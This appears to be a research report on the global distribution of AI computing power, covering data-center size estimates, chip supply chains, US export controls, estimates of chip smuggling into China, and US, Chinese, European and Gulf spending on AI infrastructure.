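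Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated its size from satellite images. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units on a building indicate how much power the chips inside can draw. Cottier and Bye excluded one zone of the campus because its buildings had too few cooling towers for AI chips. Across the other two zones, a total of four buildings had dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

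Three of the four buildings appeared to be running, based on water vapor over a cooling tower and colored blurs around the fans. Cottier and Bye estimated from Huawei's chip sales that these three held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100-equivalents in all, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, is the largest in the world and has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger. Horinger is now about as large as the world's largest data center was in August 2024.

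The compute available for a training run is

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

where utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. The calculation below rests on four assumptions:

- Each H100-equivalent has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. This is the 16-bit speed. The 8-bit speed is about twice as high, judging by the figures in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.
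- Utilization is 40% at both sites.
- The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.
- Every chip at the site works on the same run.

Horinger: 81,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Colossus 2: 1,100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Training the hypothetical trillion-parameter model described earlier, which needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would take about 43 days at Horinger and three days at Colossus 2. Horinger would need 3.7 years to do what Colossus 2 can do in 100 days. Horinger's size is uncertain, so its 100-day total could be anywhere from 1.2 to 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

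The assumption about utilization probably favors Horinger, since Huawei's chips and software have less of a track record in very large training runs than Nvidia's. The assumption that every chip works on one run is unrealistic for both sites. Epoch AI lists three users for Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor), and Huawei's site probably has many customers too.

A Chinese developer can also train outside China. The DayOne data center at Nusajaya in Malaysia had about 280,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026. Under the same assumptions, a company that rented the whole site could do about 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, more than three times Horinger's total.

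The gap between the largest sites looks likely to grow. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana should have 3.7 million by then if it stays on schedule, about 26 times as many.

### Europe, the rest of Asia-Pacific and the Global South

Figures for other regions are scarcer, and many describe plans. Europe 2031 estimates Europe's share of world AI compute at roughly 5%, down from 6% or 7% in early 2025, and projects that the continent will have about 2 gigawatts of AI compute by the end of 2026. Most of that is in the Nordic countries. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined appeared to have less computing power than a single Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Anthropic uses.

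These two findings are a little hard to reconcile. Five percent of 20 million H100-equivalents is one million, and New Carlisle had about 690,000 in March 2026. Both findings can be right if much of Europe's compute is in small or unreported sites, but then Europe is even worse placed for a large training run than its 5% share suggests.

| Region | In operation or nearly so | Announced |
|---|---|---|
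| Europe | About 5% of world AI compute | About 21 GW by 2031 |
| Japan | No figure | Sites of several hundred megawatts |
| South Korea | No major AI site publicly known in June 2026 | 4 GW |
| Malaysia and Indonesia | 280,000 H100-equivalents at Nusajaya, 84,000 at Batam | 490,000 at Nusajaya, due in October 2026 |
| Gulf | 250,000 H100-equivalents at Stargate UAE, due in December 2026 | 5 GW in the UAE, 3.5 GW in Saudi Arabia |
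| India | No figure | 5 GW |
| Latin America | No figure | 2.5 GW in Brazil |
| Africa | No figure | No figure |

The figures in gigawatts come from Europe 2031, and the site sizes come from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's mid-2026 list of large sites, which covers only a minority of the world's chips, had none in Japan, South Korea, India, Latin America or Africa. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy found no major operating AI site in Australia either.

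The Gulf's computing power could grow fastest. Epoch AI projected in mid-2026 that Stargate UAE, which the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI, would grow from nothing to 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and 2 million by January 2028. The first phase would have about three times the computing power of Horinger.

Figures for all data centers, including those for websites and office software, are broader but less relevant. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) expect the United States to have 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026, China over 24, and the rest of Asia-Pacific about 15. They expect Europe, the Middle East and Africa together to have about 14, and Latin America about 2. China's share of the total would be 22%, about twice its share of AI compute.

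### How the counts go wrong

Some counts include data centers that don't exist yet. Voronoi, a website for data graphics, listed 39.6 million H100-equivalents for the United States in 2025 and more than 23 million for the United Arab Emirates. But the whole world had just over 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Voronoi also listed only 188,000 chips for the Emirates, so each chip would have to be as powerful as about 120 H100s, while Nvidia's B300 is equal to about 2.5. The ranking most likely added planned sites to finished ones.

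Other counts miss most existing computing power. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that Epoch AI's list of more than 60 large sites covered about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute in July 2026. Only three of the sites were in China. The list is a poor basis for estimating China's total because Chinese sites are harder to find. ByteDance, which occupies about a fifth of China's data center capacity, is private and rents nearly all its space. Several of the largest landlords have never listed their shares, and most of the documents are in Chinese. Everlyn and colleagues note that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. A Federal Reserve (2026) note treats the available data on Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound for similar reasons.

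Even Epoch AI's own figures for China can conflict. Its mid-2026 data put Alibaba's Zhangbei site at 130,000 H100-equivalents, well above Horinger. But in November, Cottier and Bye named only two other Chinese sites as likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and Zhangbei wasn't one of them.

Still, hidden sites probably can't close the gap with the United States. To do so, China would need about seven times the compute that Epoch AI has found there, and chipmakers' sales limit how many chips hidden sites could hold, even allowing for smuggling. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, against a world total of about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. The Chinese government's own figure isn't high either. An official speech, pointed out by a ChinaTalk reader, put China's AI compute at 1.59 million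 petaflops at the end of 2025. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip, that is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside the country.

The choice of unit can double a country's share. *Europe 2031* puts China's share of the world's AI compute at 11.5% when measured in gigawatts but about 5% in H100-equivalents, using the same ownership data, because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. Shares also go out of date quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that the United States had about 75% of AI supercomputer performance and China 15%, with Britain, Germany and Japan playing marginal roles. People still quote those numbers, but quarterly sales of AI compute have been doubling every nine months, so most of today's chips weren't in that count.

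The most common mistake is probably to count foreign-owned data centers as part of the host country's strength. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes activities that belong to a country's companies from activities that take place on its territory, and warns that neither alone establishes government control. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the report's map of the AI supply chain, but only one of the mapped activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four of the mapped activities take place in Vietnam.

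The same problem affects the data centers in the table above. The large site at Sines in Portugal counts toward Europe's total, but Microsoft uses it. The Nusajaya site makes Malaysia look stronger in AI than Japan, though no Malaysian company is training a frontier model there. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American-owned sites also help Chinese models spread. A count by location would credit a data center in New York State entirely to the United States, even though G42 uses chips there.

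## Who can get more chips: the supply chain and export controls

The American lead in computing power looks likely to grow for several years. Nvidia, the American company that designs more AI chips than any other, will ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Huawei, China's largest designer, will make about 880,000, less than 4% of Nvidia's total. But Nvidia relies on factories in Taiwan to make its chips, using memory from South Korea and machines from the Netherlands. The US government has spent four years trying to keep the products of this supply chain out of China.

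### How an AI chip is made

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon, called dies. Nvidia designs the logic die, which does the arithmetic, and TSMC in Taiwan prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with lithography machines. The Dutch company ASML makes nearly all the advanced machines (Blablová and Rahman, 2025, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*).

A fast logic die is wasted if it has to wait for data, so each one sits beside several stacks of memory dies, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the last step, packaging, TSMC mounts the logic and memory on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with thousands of fine copper connections. A single logic die can't be much larger than 850 square millimeters, so designers now place several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM.

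| Step | Main suppliers for American AI chips | China's nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia (United States) | Huawei, three to four years behind |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | No advanced machines likely until after 2030 |
| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials and Lam Research (United States), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Naura, Hwatsing |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC, with half of TSMC's transistor density |
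| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | CXMT and XMC, two generations behind |
| Packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, a relative strength |

No region can do all of this alone. The United States has the best designs and many of the tools, but it can't print advanced chips without machines from the Dutch company ASML, which every leading AI chip depends on. Europe designs no leading AI chip itself. Taiwan needs Dutch machines, Korean memory and American designs. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could therefore each seriously damage American AI if they chose to. The United States has leverage over them too, because its foreign direct product rule extends American licensing to some goods that foreign companies make with American technology. It can use the rule to forbid TSMC to make advanced AI chips for Chinese customers.

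China is trying to build every step at home, and its weakest steps are fabrication and memory. SMIC, its leading chip manufacturer, works with older lithography machines, and more of its dies come out faulty. If defects are spread evenly over a wafer, then

share of good dies = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

In Epoch AI's example, a factory with a 70% yield (the share of dies that work) on 137 mm² smartphone chips would have a yield of only 12% on 800 mm² AI chips. By the same formula, the yield would be about 18% for the 665 mm² dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C and about 35% for the 400 mm² dies in its newer Ascend 950. Huawei probably shrank the dies for this reason, though a smaller die also does less computation. Blablová and Rahman cite reported yields of under 50% at SMIC and 90% at TSMC for an older generation of chips.

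### Export controls since October 2022

Export controls are government limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or computing services to foreign buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, administers the US controls. In October 2022 it banned sales to China of any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* says one aim was to "choke off China's access to the future of AI".

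Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip just weak enough to sell legally. BIS restricted the H800 in October 2023, and Nvidia then introduced the H20. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before BIS began to require a license for them in April 2025.

Components were harder to control than finished chips. By the time BIS restricted HBM in December 2024, Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million stacks in the preceding months, enough for one to two million Huawei chips. Huawei also got around the ban on using TSMC by buying roughly $500 million of wafers in 2024 through another company, Sophgo. The December 2024 package added 140 companies to the US trade blacklist and exempted countries that adopted matching controls, such as Japan and the Netherlands. Without those controls, Chinese factories could replace many American tools with Japanese or Dutch ones.

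The United States loosened its export controls in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule. In July it allowed H20 sales to China again, although Beijing then restricted imports of the chip. On December 8 it announced that it would approve sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply in any year before 2028 or 2029.

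Sales don't seem to have reached that scale. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors to expect no revenue from China. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in the latest quarter.

#### The rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could often rent chips they couldn't buy. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had not counted cloud computing as an export for nearly twenty years, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The Chinese company INF Tech rented 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Tencent signed contracts worth $1.2 billion for 15,000 more through a Japanese provider, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which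 would redefine exports to include remote access.

BIS took a different route in the rule that came into force on November 19, 2026. The rule regulates the chips and not the rental service. A seller now needs a license to export advanced AI chips to any country if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 that is

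1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Huawei's Horinger site has more than 100 times as much computing power, and the Nusajaya site in Malaysia has nearly 370 times as much. A Chinese company could still rent enough for small experiments without triggering the rule, but nowhere near enough to train a frontier model. It can't easily split a large order between sites either, because linked data centers count as one. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a license.

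The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. It restores license requirements for groups of countries that include the Gulf states, so the Gulf's plans for giant data centers depend on US approval. And it formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

The rule may still leave Chinese firms able to rent chips in American data centers. BIS (2026) described its target as remote computing through data centers in third countries, and chips that stay in the United States are not exported. Carnegie Endowment (2026) had warned in May that restricting only foreign rentals would encourage Chinese firms to rent directly from American data centers.

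#### The bills before Congress

Three bills would put more of this policy into law. By December 9, 2026, the House had included all three in its final version of the annual defense bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law.

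The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. Washington already refuses to license Blackwell sales, so the bill would mainly stop an administration from changing its mind, as it did over the H20 and H200. The bill also covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centers. To curb smuggling, the Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for chips shipped abroad.

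The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines and would give allied countries 150 days to align their controls. An earlier draft would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened this to a requirement for American permission. Limits on servicing could matter more than limits on new sales, since SMIC depends on keeping its existing machines working. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

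### How many chips Huawei can make

Memory is what limits Huawei's production at present, so Epoch AI estimated how many chips the company could make with memory from each source in 2026:

| Source of memory | Chip | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably Chinese | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 |
| HBM stockpiled before the ban or smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |
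| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 |

Huawei's total is 1.5 million chips, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips average about 0.6 of an H100 each in computing power, and Nvidia's about 3.9. Huawei's combined computing power is therefore just under 4% of Nvidia's, and only 6% even at the ends of Epoch AI's ranges most favorable to Huawei.

The stockpile should run out in 2026. For later years Epoch AI modeled what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, starting from forecasts of how many wafers CXMT will devote to it: 30,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. It assumed that Huawei would get 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. The gap with Nvidia is then the product of two ratios:

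gap in output = gap in usable memory × gap in computing power per gigabyte of memory

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Chinese memory production catches up quickly in this model, but Nvidia's chips improve so much faster than Huawei's that only half of the gap closes. In 2028, Huawei would make around 1 million H100-equivalents and Nvidia nearly 100 million.

That 1% is somewhat pessimistic because it leaves out smuggled HBM and chips with slower memory, which make up half of Huawei's units in 2026. Huawei's published plans don't include making more of the slower-memory chips, but it could change those plans. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers provided in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would still be only 11% of Nvidia's. In an optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is 12% to 18% of Nvidia's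 expected output in 2028.

The estimates of smuggled memory are the least certain part of the model. Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in revenue at two distributors that allegedly smuggle HBM, and calls them highly speculative. Still, McGuire reached similar conclusions a year earlier by a simpler method, multiplying guesses about each company's production by the chip performance on its roadmap. By that method, Huawei's output in 2027 would be 2% of Nvidia's, even with a very generous estimate of 4 million Huawei chips. Both analyses compare Huawei with Nvidia, not China with the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei makes about 80% of China's AI chips, so China's total is perhaps a quarter larger than Huawei's. But Nvidia's figures also exclude the large numbers of AI chips designed by Google and Amazon.

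The gap is probably wider in practice, because Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei is more competitive at linking chips together. It plans to ship systems of 8,192 chips in late 2026, while Nvidia's standard rack has 72. However, distant chips in Huawei's system share slower connections.

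### Smuggled and rented chips

China gets chips from abroad as well as from its own factories. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in the country.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips from both ends of the smuggling route. To measure diversion, it used indictments and news investigations to add up the chips that had allegedly left legitimate channels, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the figure for allegations that might be false and shipments that might never have arrived, and raised it for undetected smuggling. For example, if investigators find a quarter of all smuggled chips, 150,000 confirmed chips imply a total of 600,000. The median estimate from the diversion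 end was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI estimated resale by multiplying the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists had found dozens of sellers, and Epoch AI used a range of 38 to 150 for 2024. Each seller could have sold anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI then added an allowance for buyers who bypass the market and arrange their own imports, which gave a median of 700,000 chips. It calculated the ranges for its estimates by running simulations that drew thousands of random values for each uncertain quantity. Its final estimate is a weighted average of the two sides.

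The agreement between the two sides is reassuring, but some of the same chips may appear in both. About nine-tenths of the alleged diversion comes from two cases. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, but the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of that to China. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centers appeared to hold about 50,000 fewer chips than it had imported. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which Epoch AI put between 10% and 80%.

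Rented chips may matter even more than smuggled ones, since ChinaTalk found that they made up over a third of the computing power available to Chinese companies. Moonshot AI rents the chips it trains on and prefers overseas providers. It expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*, reports that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and may now have to wait until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

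If a lab releases a model every 12 months instead of every six, its newest model is six months old on average instead of three. Moonshot would therefore fall about three months further behind, even if each new model were as close to the American frontier as the last one. This estimate of the rule's effect is rough and weakly supported. The expected slowdown comes from unnamed sources and assumes that Moonshot loses access to all the chips it rents now, but it may get licenses for some of them or find other chips inside China.

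### Do the controls preserve the American lead?

McGuire argues that the American lead in AI rests entirely on computing power, because China matches or beats the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. That probably overstates China's position, but Chinese developers do describe chips as their main problem, and DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to computing power as its biggest constraint.

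Critics think the export controls will help create the Chinese competitor they are meant to hold back. Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI chip market, so Huawei had few demanding customers. Now Chinese labs have to run more of their work on Huawei's chips. Their engineers find faults in the software and Huawei fixes them, which makes the chips easier for other labs to use. Nvidia's software improved similarly. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in 2025 that "China is right behind us," and the Trump administration cited competition from Huawei as one reason to sell the H200 to China.

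This argument has some merit for software, but more customers don't give SMIC better lithography machines or more HBM. Beijing was also trying to replace foreign chips well before 2022, and its 2017 AI plan named hardware as a weakness. Its restrictions on H20 imports are another problem for the critics. If Beijing meant to protect Huawei, American willingness to sell would not have kept China dependent on Nvidia. McGuire thinks the restrictions were more likely a negotiating tactic to get better chips. In that case, China would buy the better chips, and its labs would have more computing power for training.

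Chinese labs trail American ones by only four to eight months on broad tests, with a small fraction of America's computing power. Some argue that scarcity has made them more efficient, and that chips may therefore matter less than supporters of the controls assume. But about half of the computing power that ChinaTalk counted was smuggled or rented abroad, so the controls have never been fully in force. Also, when a Chinese lab publishes a way to train with fewer chips, American labs can use it on far more chips.

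The best evidence that controls are redirecting Chinese industry is LogicFolding, Huawei's plan to stack logic dies, which would fit more transistors into a chip without better lithography. American export controls don't cover most of the bonding tools it requires. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of such tools, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. But Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an AI chip until 2030, whereas Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips in 2028.

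The controls therefore help the United States early, and any harm to it would come mostly after 2030. If developers build transformative AI this decade, the controls probably make an American system more likely to be first. If it takes until the late 2030s, a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry could have caught up, and the controls might have sped up its development.

### A crisis over Taiwan

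A blockade or invasion of Taiwan could make all of these forecasts wrong. It would probably stop most production of American AI chips almost at once, while SMIC's factories on the mainland could keep running. TSMC has a factory in Arizona, but nearly all advanced AI chips are still packaged in Taiwan. Samsung and Intel have advanced factories elsewhere, but moving a chip design to them would probably take more than a year.

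China has its own chip factories but still relies heavily on Taiwan. About two-thirds of the computing power in ChinaTalk's count came from imported, smuggled or rented chips, most of which were presumably made by Taiwan's TSMC. Many of Huawei's 910C chips also contain TSMC dies.

If Taiwanese production stopped, chips already installed would keep working, which favors the country with more of them. The United States had roughly 11 to 14 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026. Huawei would need more than a decade to match that stock at 1 million a year, its projected output for 2028, and about a year at the optimistic rate for 2030. But a crisis would probably also cut SMIC off from ASML's engineers and from foreign materials, which makes the optimistic rate hard to believe in that situation. Western Europe, Japan and the Gulf would be worse off than the United States or China, because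 they have far fewer chips installed and no factories that could soon replace TSMC's.

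## Money and electricity for building data centers

Data center investment in 2026 will be about $800 billion in the United States and $139 billion in China, according to Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*. No other region is close to either country. The ranking below the United States depends on how analysts count AI money, since Europe is ahead of China in private investment but far behind it in construction.

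### Private investment

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts the money that venture capitalists and other investors put into AI companies through private deals. American companies received $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion that Chinese companies received. European companies received $20.9 billion, including $5.9 billion in Britain and $4.4 billion in France. The totals were $4.1 billion for India, $2.0 billion for Saudi Arabia, $1.8 billion for South Korea and $1.1 billion for Japan.

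These figures are a poor guide to who can afford a frontier model. They omit Chinese state funds and whatever companies pay for out of their own profits, as Alibaba and Tencent have done for many of their data centers. The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power* (2026) reports that CICC, a state-backed Chinese investment firm, found that American venture capital investment in AI was nearly 30 times China's in 2025, while spending by big technology companies was only six times China's.

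The figures for China are also out of date. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI raised about 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion yuan ($27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, according to Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), a Chinese summary of Rhodium's findings. American fundraising has also grown sharply. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $172 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than ten times the total for all Chinese AI startups, according to Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*.

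### Building budgets

Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lasting assets such as buildings and chips. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up the 2026 plans of the four largest American spenders:

| Company | Planned capex, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion |

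The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars in 2027 is likely. Rhodium's $139 billion for China covers 13 companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and the state telecom companies, and is about twice what they spent in 2025. The ratings agency Moody's expects China's leading technology companies to spend $140–165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027 (Caixin Global, 2026).

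The United States therefore spends about six times as much as China on construction, not 23 times as much. Europe falls well behind China because no European company has a budget on this scale.

Capex totals overstate how much American companies spend on data centers in the United States. Amazon's budget also pays for warehouses, and its cloud business accounted for only $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter. American companies also spend part of their budgets abroad. Microsoft has pledged $17.5 billion for AI infrastructure in India, and Google has pledged $6.4 billion for data centers in Germany.

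American and Chinese companies are now spending about as much as their businesses bring in. Fitzgerald found that Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and capital spending) in the third quarter. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together went from a surplus of 170 billion yuan in 2025 to a deficit of 16 billion in the first half of 2026. American companies have covered the difference by borrowing. Five of them borrowed $163 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $90 billion in all of 2025. Chinese companies depend more on bank loans and on selling shares, and Rhodium Group thinks their expansion could stall if the stock market cools.

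### Developers' revenue and Anthropic's listing

Developers need revenue to keep paying for compute once investors stop funding them. Epoch AI (2026) found that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Together, the six leading Chinese firms earn about 10% as much from AI as those two companies, according to Epoch AI. 张 reports in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%* that ByteDance leads with about $4 billion a year, followed by Alibaba with $2.4 billion and Z.ai with $1.8 billion. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover access to their models, so the true gap is somewhat smaller. France's Mistral had annualized revenue of about $400 million in Stanford's data.

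Chinese developers' revenue is low partly because many of them give their models away. Z.ai published the parameters of GLM 5.3 Flash in August 2026, and a day later 12 other companies were selling access to it. Within 20 days, Z.ai's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, fell from 88% to 22%.

Anthropic spent just under $10 billion on computing power and related infrastructure from July to September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. That is almost as much as the six Chinese firms together earn from AI in a year. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models."

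The stock market has widened the difference. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, in an offering of about $81 billion, the largest on record, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That single offering was almost twice all equity investment in Chinese AI between January and late August, which came to 282 billion yuan, or about $42 billion. Anthropic was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading. The shares fell below the offer price within a week, as Terrats noted in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026), but by December 4 they were about 45% above it. Because the share price is so volatile, Anthropic can't be sure of raising as much again.

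### State funds

Chinese authorities set up government guidance funds to earn a return and advance industrial policy. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Private investment from 2013 to 2025 came to $757.3 billion in the United States, 5.7 times China's $131.8 billion. Adding the guidance funds to China's total reduces the ratio to 2.4.

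The true ratio is probably higher than 2.4, because the guidance funds' total covers a longer period and the sum may count some money twice. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* notes that state investors have led some of the largest financing rounds. American public spending makes little difference, since Stanford HAI puts federal AI contracts and grants at $20.4 billion for 2013 to 2024. Adding state money to China's building budgets would also be a mistake, because Rhodium's 13 companies already include the state-controlled China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom.

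China's largest public program is a draft plan to spend about $295 billion over five years on a national network of AI data centers that would use 80% Chinese technology, according to Constantin (2026), in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*. The four American companies spent the plan's annual budget of $59 billion in less than four weeks last quarter, but it is more than Anthropic's entire compute bill, which was running at close to $40 billion a year. Beijing could afford to fund one developer at the American level, but it couldn't buy that developer the same chips. So far it has preferred to fund the chip industry. State investors supply about 25% of direct investment in Chinese AI but 47% in chips and servers.

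Private investment figures understate the Gulf's resources more than any other region's, because Gulf state funds manage several trillion dollars. Some of that money goes to American projects such as Stargate, which the Emirati fund MGX helped launch with OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese company SoftBank. Stargate plans to spend up to $500 billion on data centers in the United States by 2029. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, has a $5 billion infrastructure deal with Amazon. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

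Japan's government announced in 2024 that it would provide at least ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) for chips and AI by 2030, much of it for chip factories. India's main public program, the IndiaAI Mission, has a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years, one-fourteenth the size of Microsoft's pledge to India.

| Region | Private AI investment, 2025 | Data center spending, 2026 | Developers' annualized revenue, 2026 | Public programs |
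|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $285.9 billion | About $800 billion | $105 billion (two firms) | $20.4 billion in contracts and grants, 2013–2024 |
| China | $12.4 billion | $139 billion | About $11 billion (six firms) | $295 billion over five years, in draft |
| Europe | $20.9 billion | No figure | $0.4 billion (Mistral) | €30 billion for seven computing centers |
| Japan | $1.1 billion | No figure | No figure | ¥10 trillion by 2030, including chips |
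| India | $4.1 billion | No figure | No figure | $1.25 billion over five years |
| Saudi Arabia | $2.0 billion | No figure | No figure | State funds, with no separate AI total |

### What Europe's €30 billion would buy

The European Commission plans seven "gigafactories", large computing centers for AI, at a cost of about €30 billion (about $35 billion at $1.17 to the euro). Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, described the plan to EU leaders in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (2026).

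Huawei's site at Horinger gives one price for comparison. Epoch AI estimates that it cost $6.4 billion for 170 megawatts of computing equipment:

$6.4 billion ÷ 0.17 gigawatts ≈ $38 billion per gigawatt

American sites cost more. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told investors in 2025 that a gigawatt of data center capacity costs $50–60 billion, including the chips. Huang has a commercial interest because Nvidia sells those chips, but OpenAI's original plan for Stargate, $500 billion for 10 gigawatts, also works out to $50 billion per gigawatt.

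| Price per gigawatt | Power for $35 billion | Average for each of seven sites |
|---|---|---|
| $38 billion (Horinger) | 0.92 GW | 132 MW |
| $50 billion (American site, low) | 0.70 GW | 100 MW |
| $60 billion (American site, high) | 0.58 GW | 83 MW |

Even at Huawei's price, the average European center would be smaller than Horinger. The American prices are more realistic for Europe, which would presumably buy Nvidia's chips.

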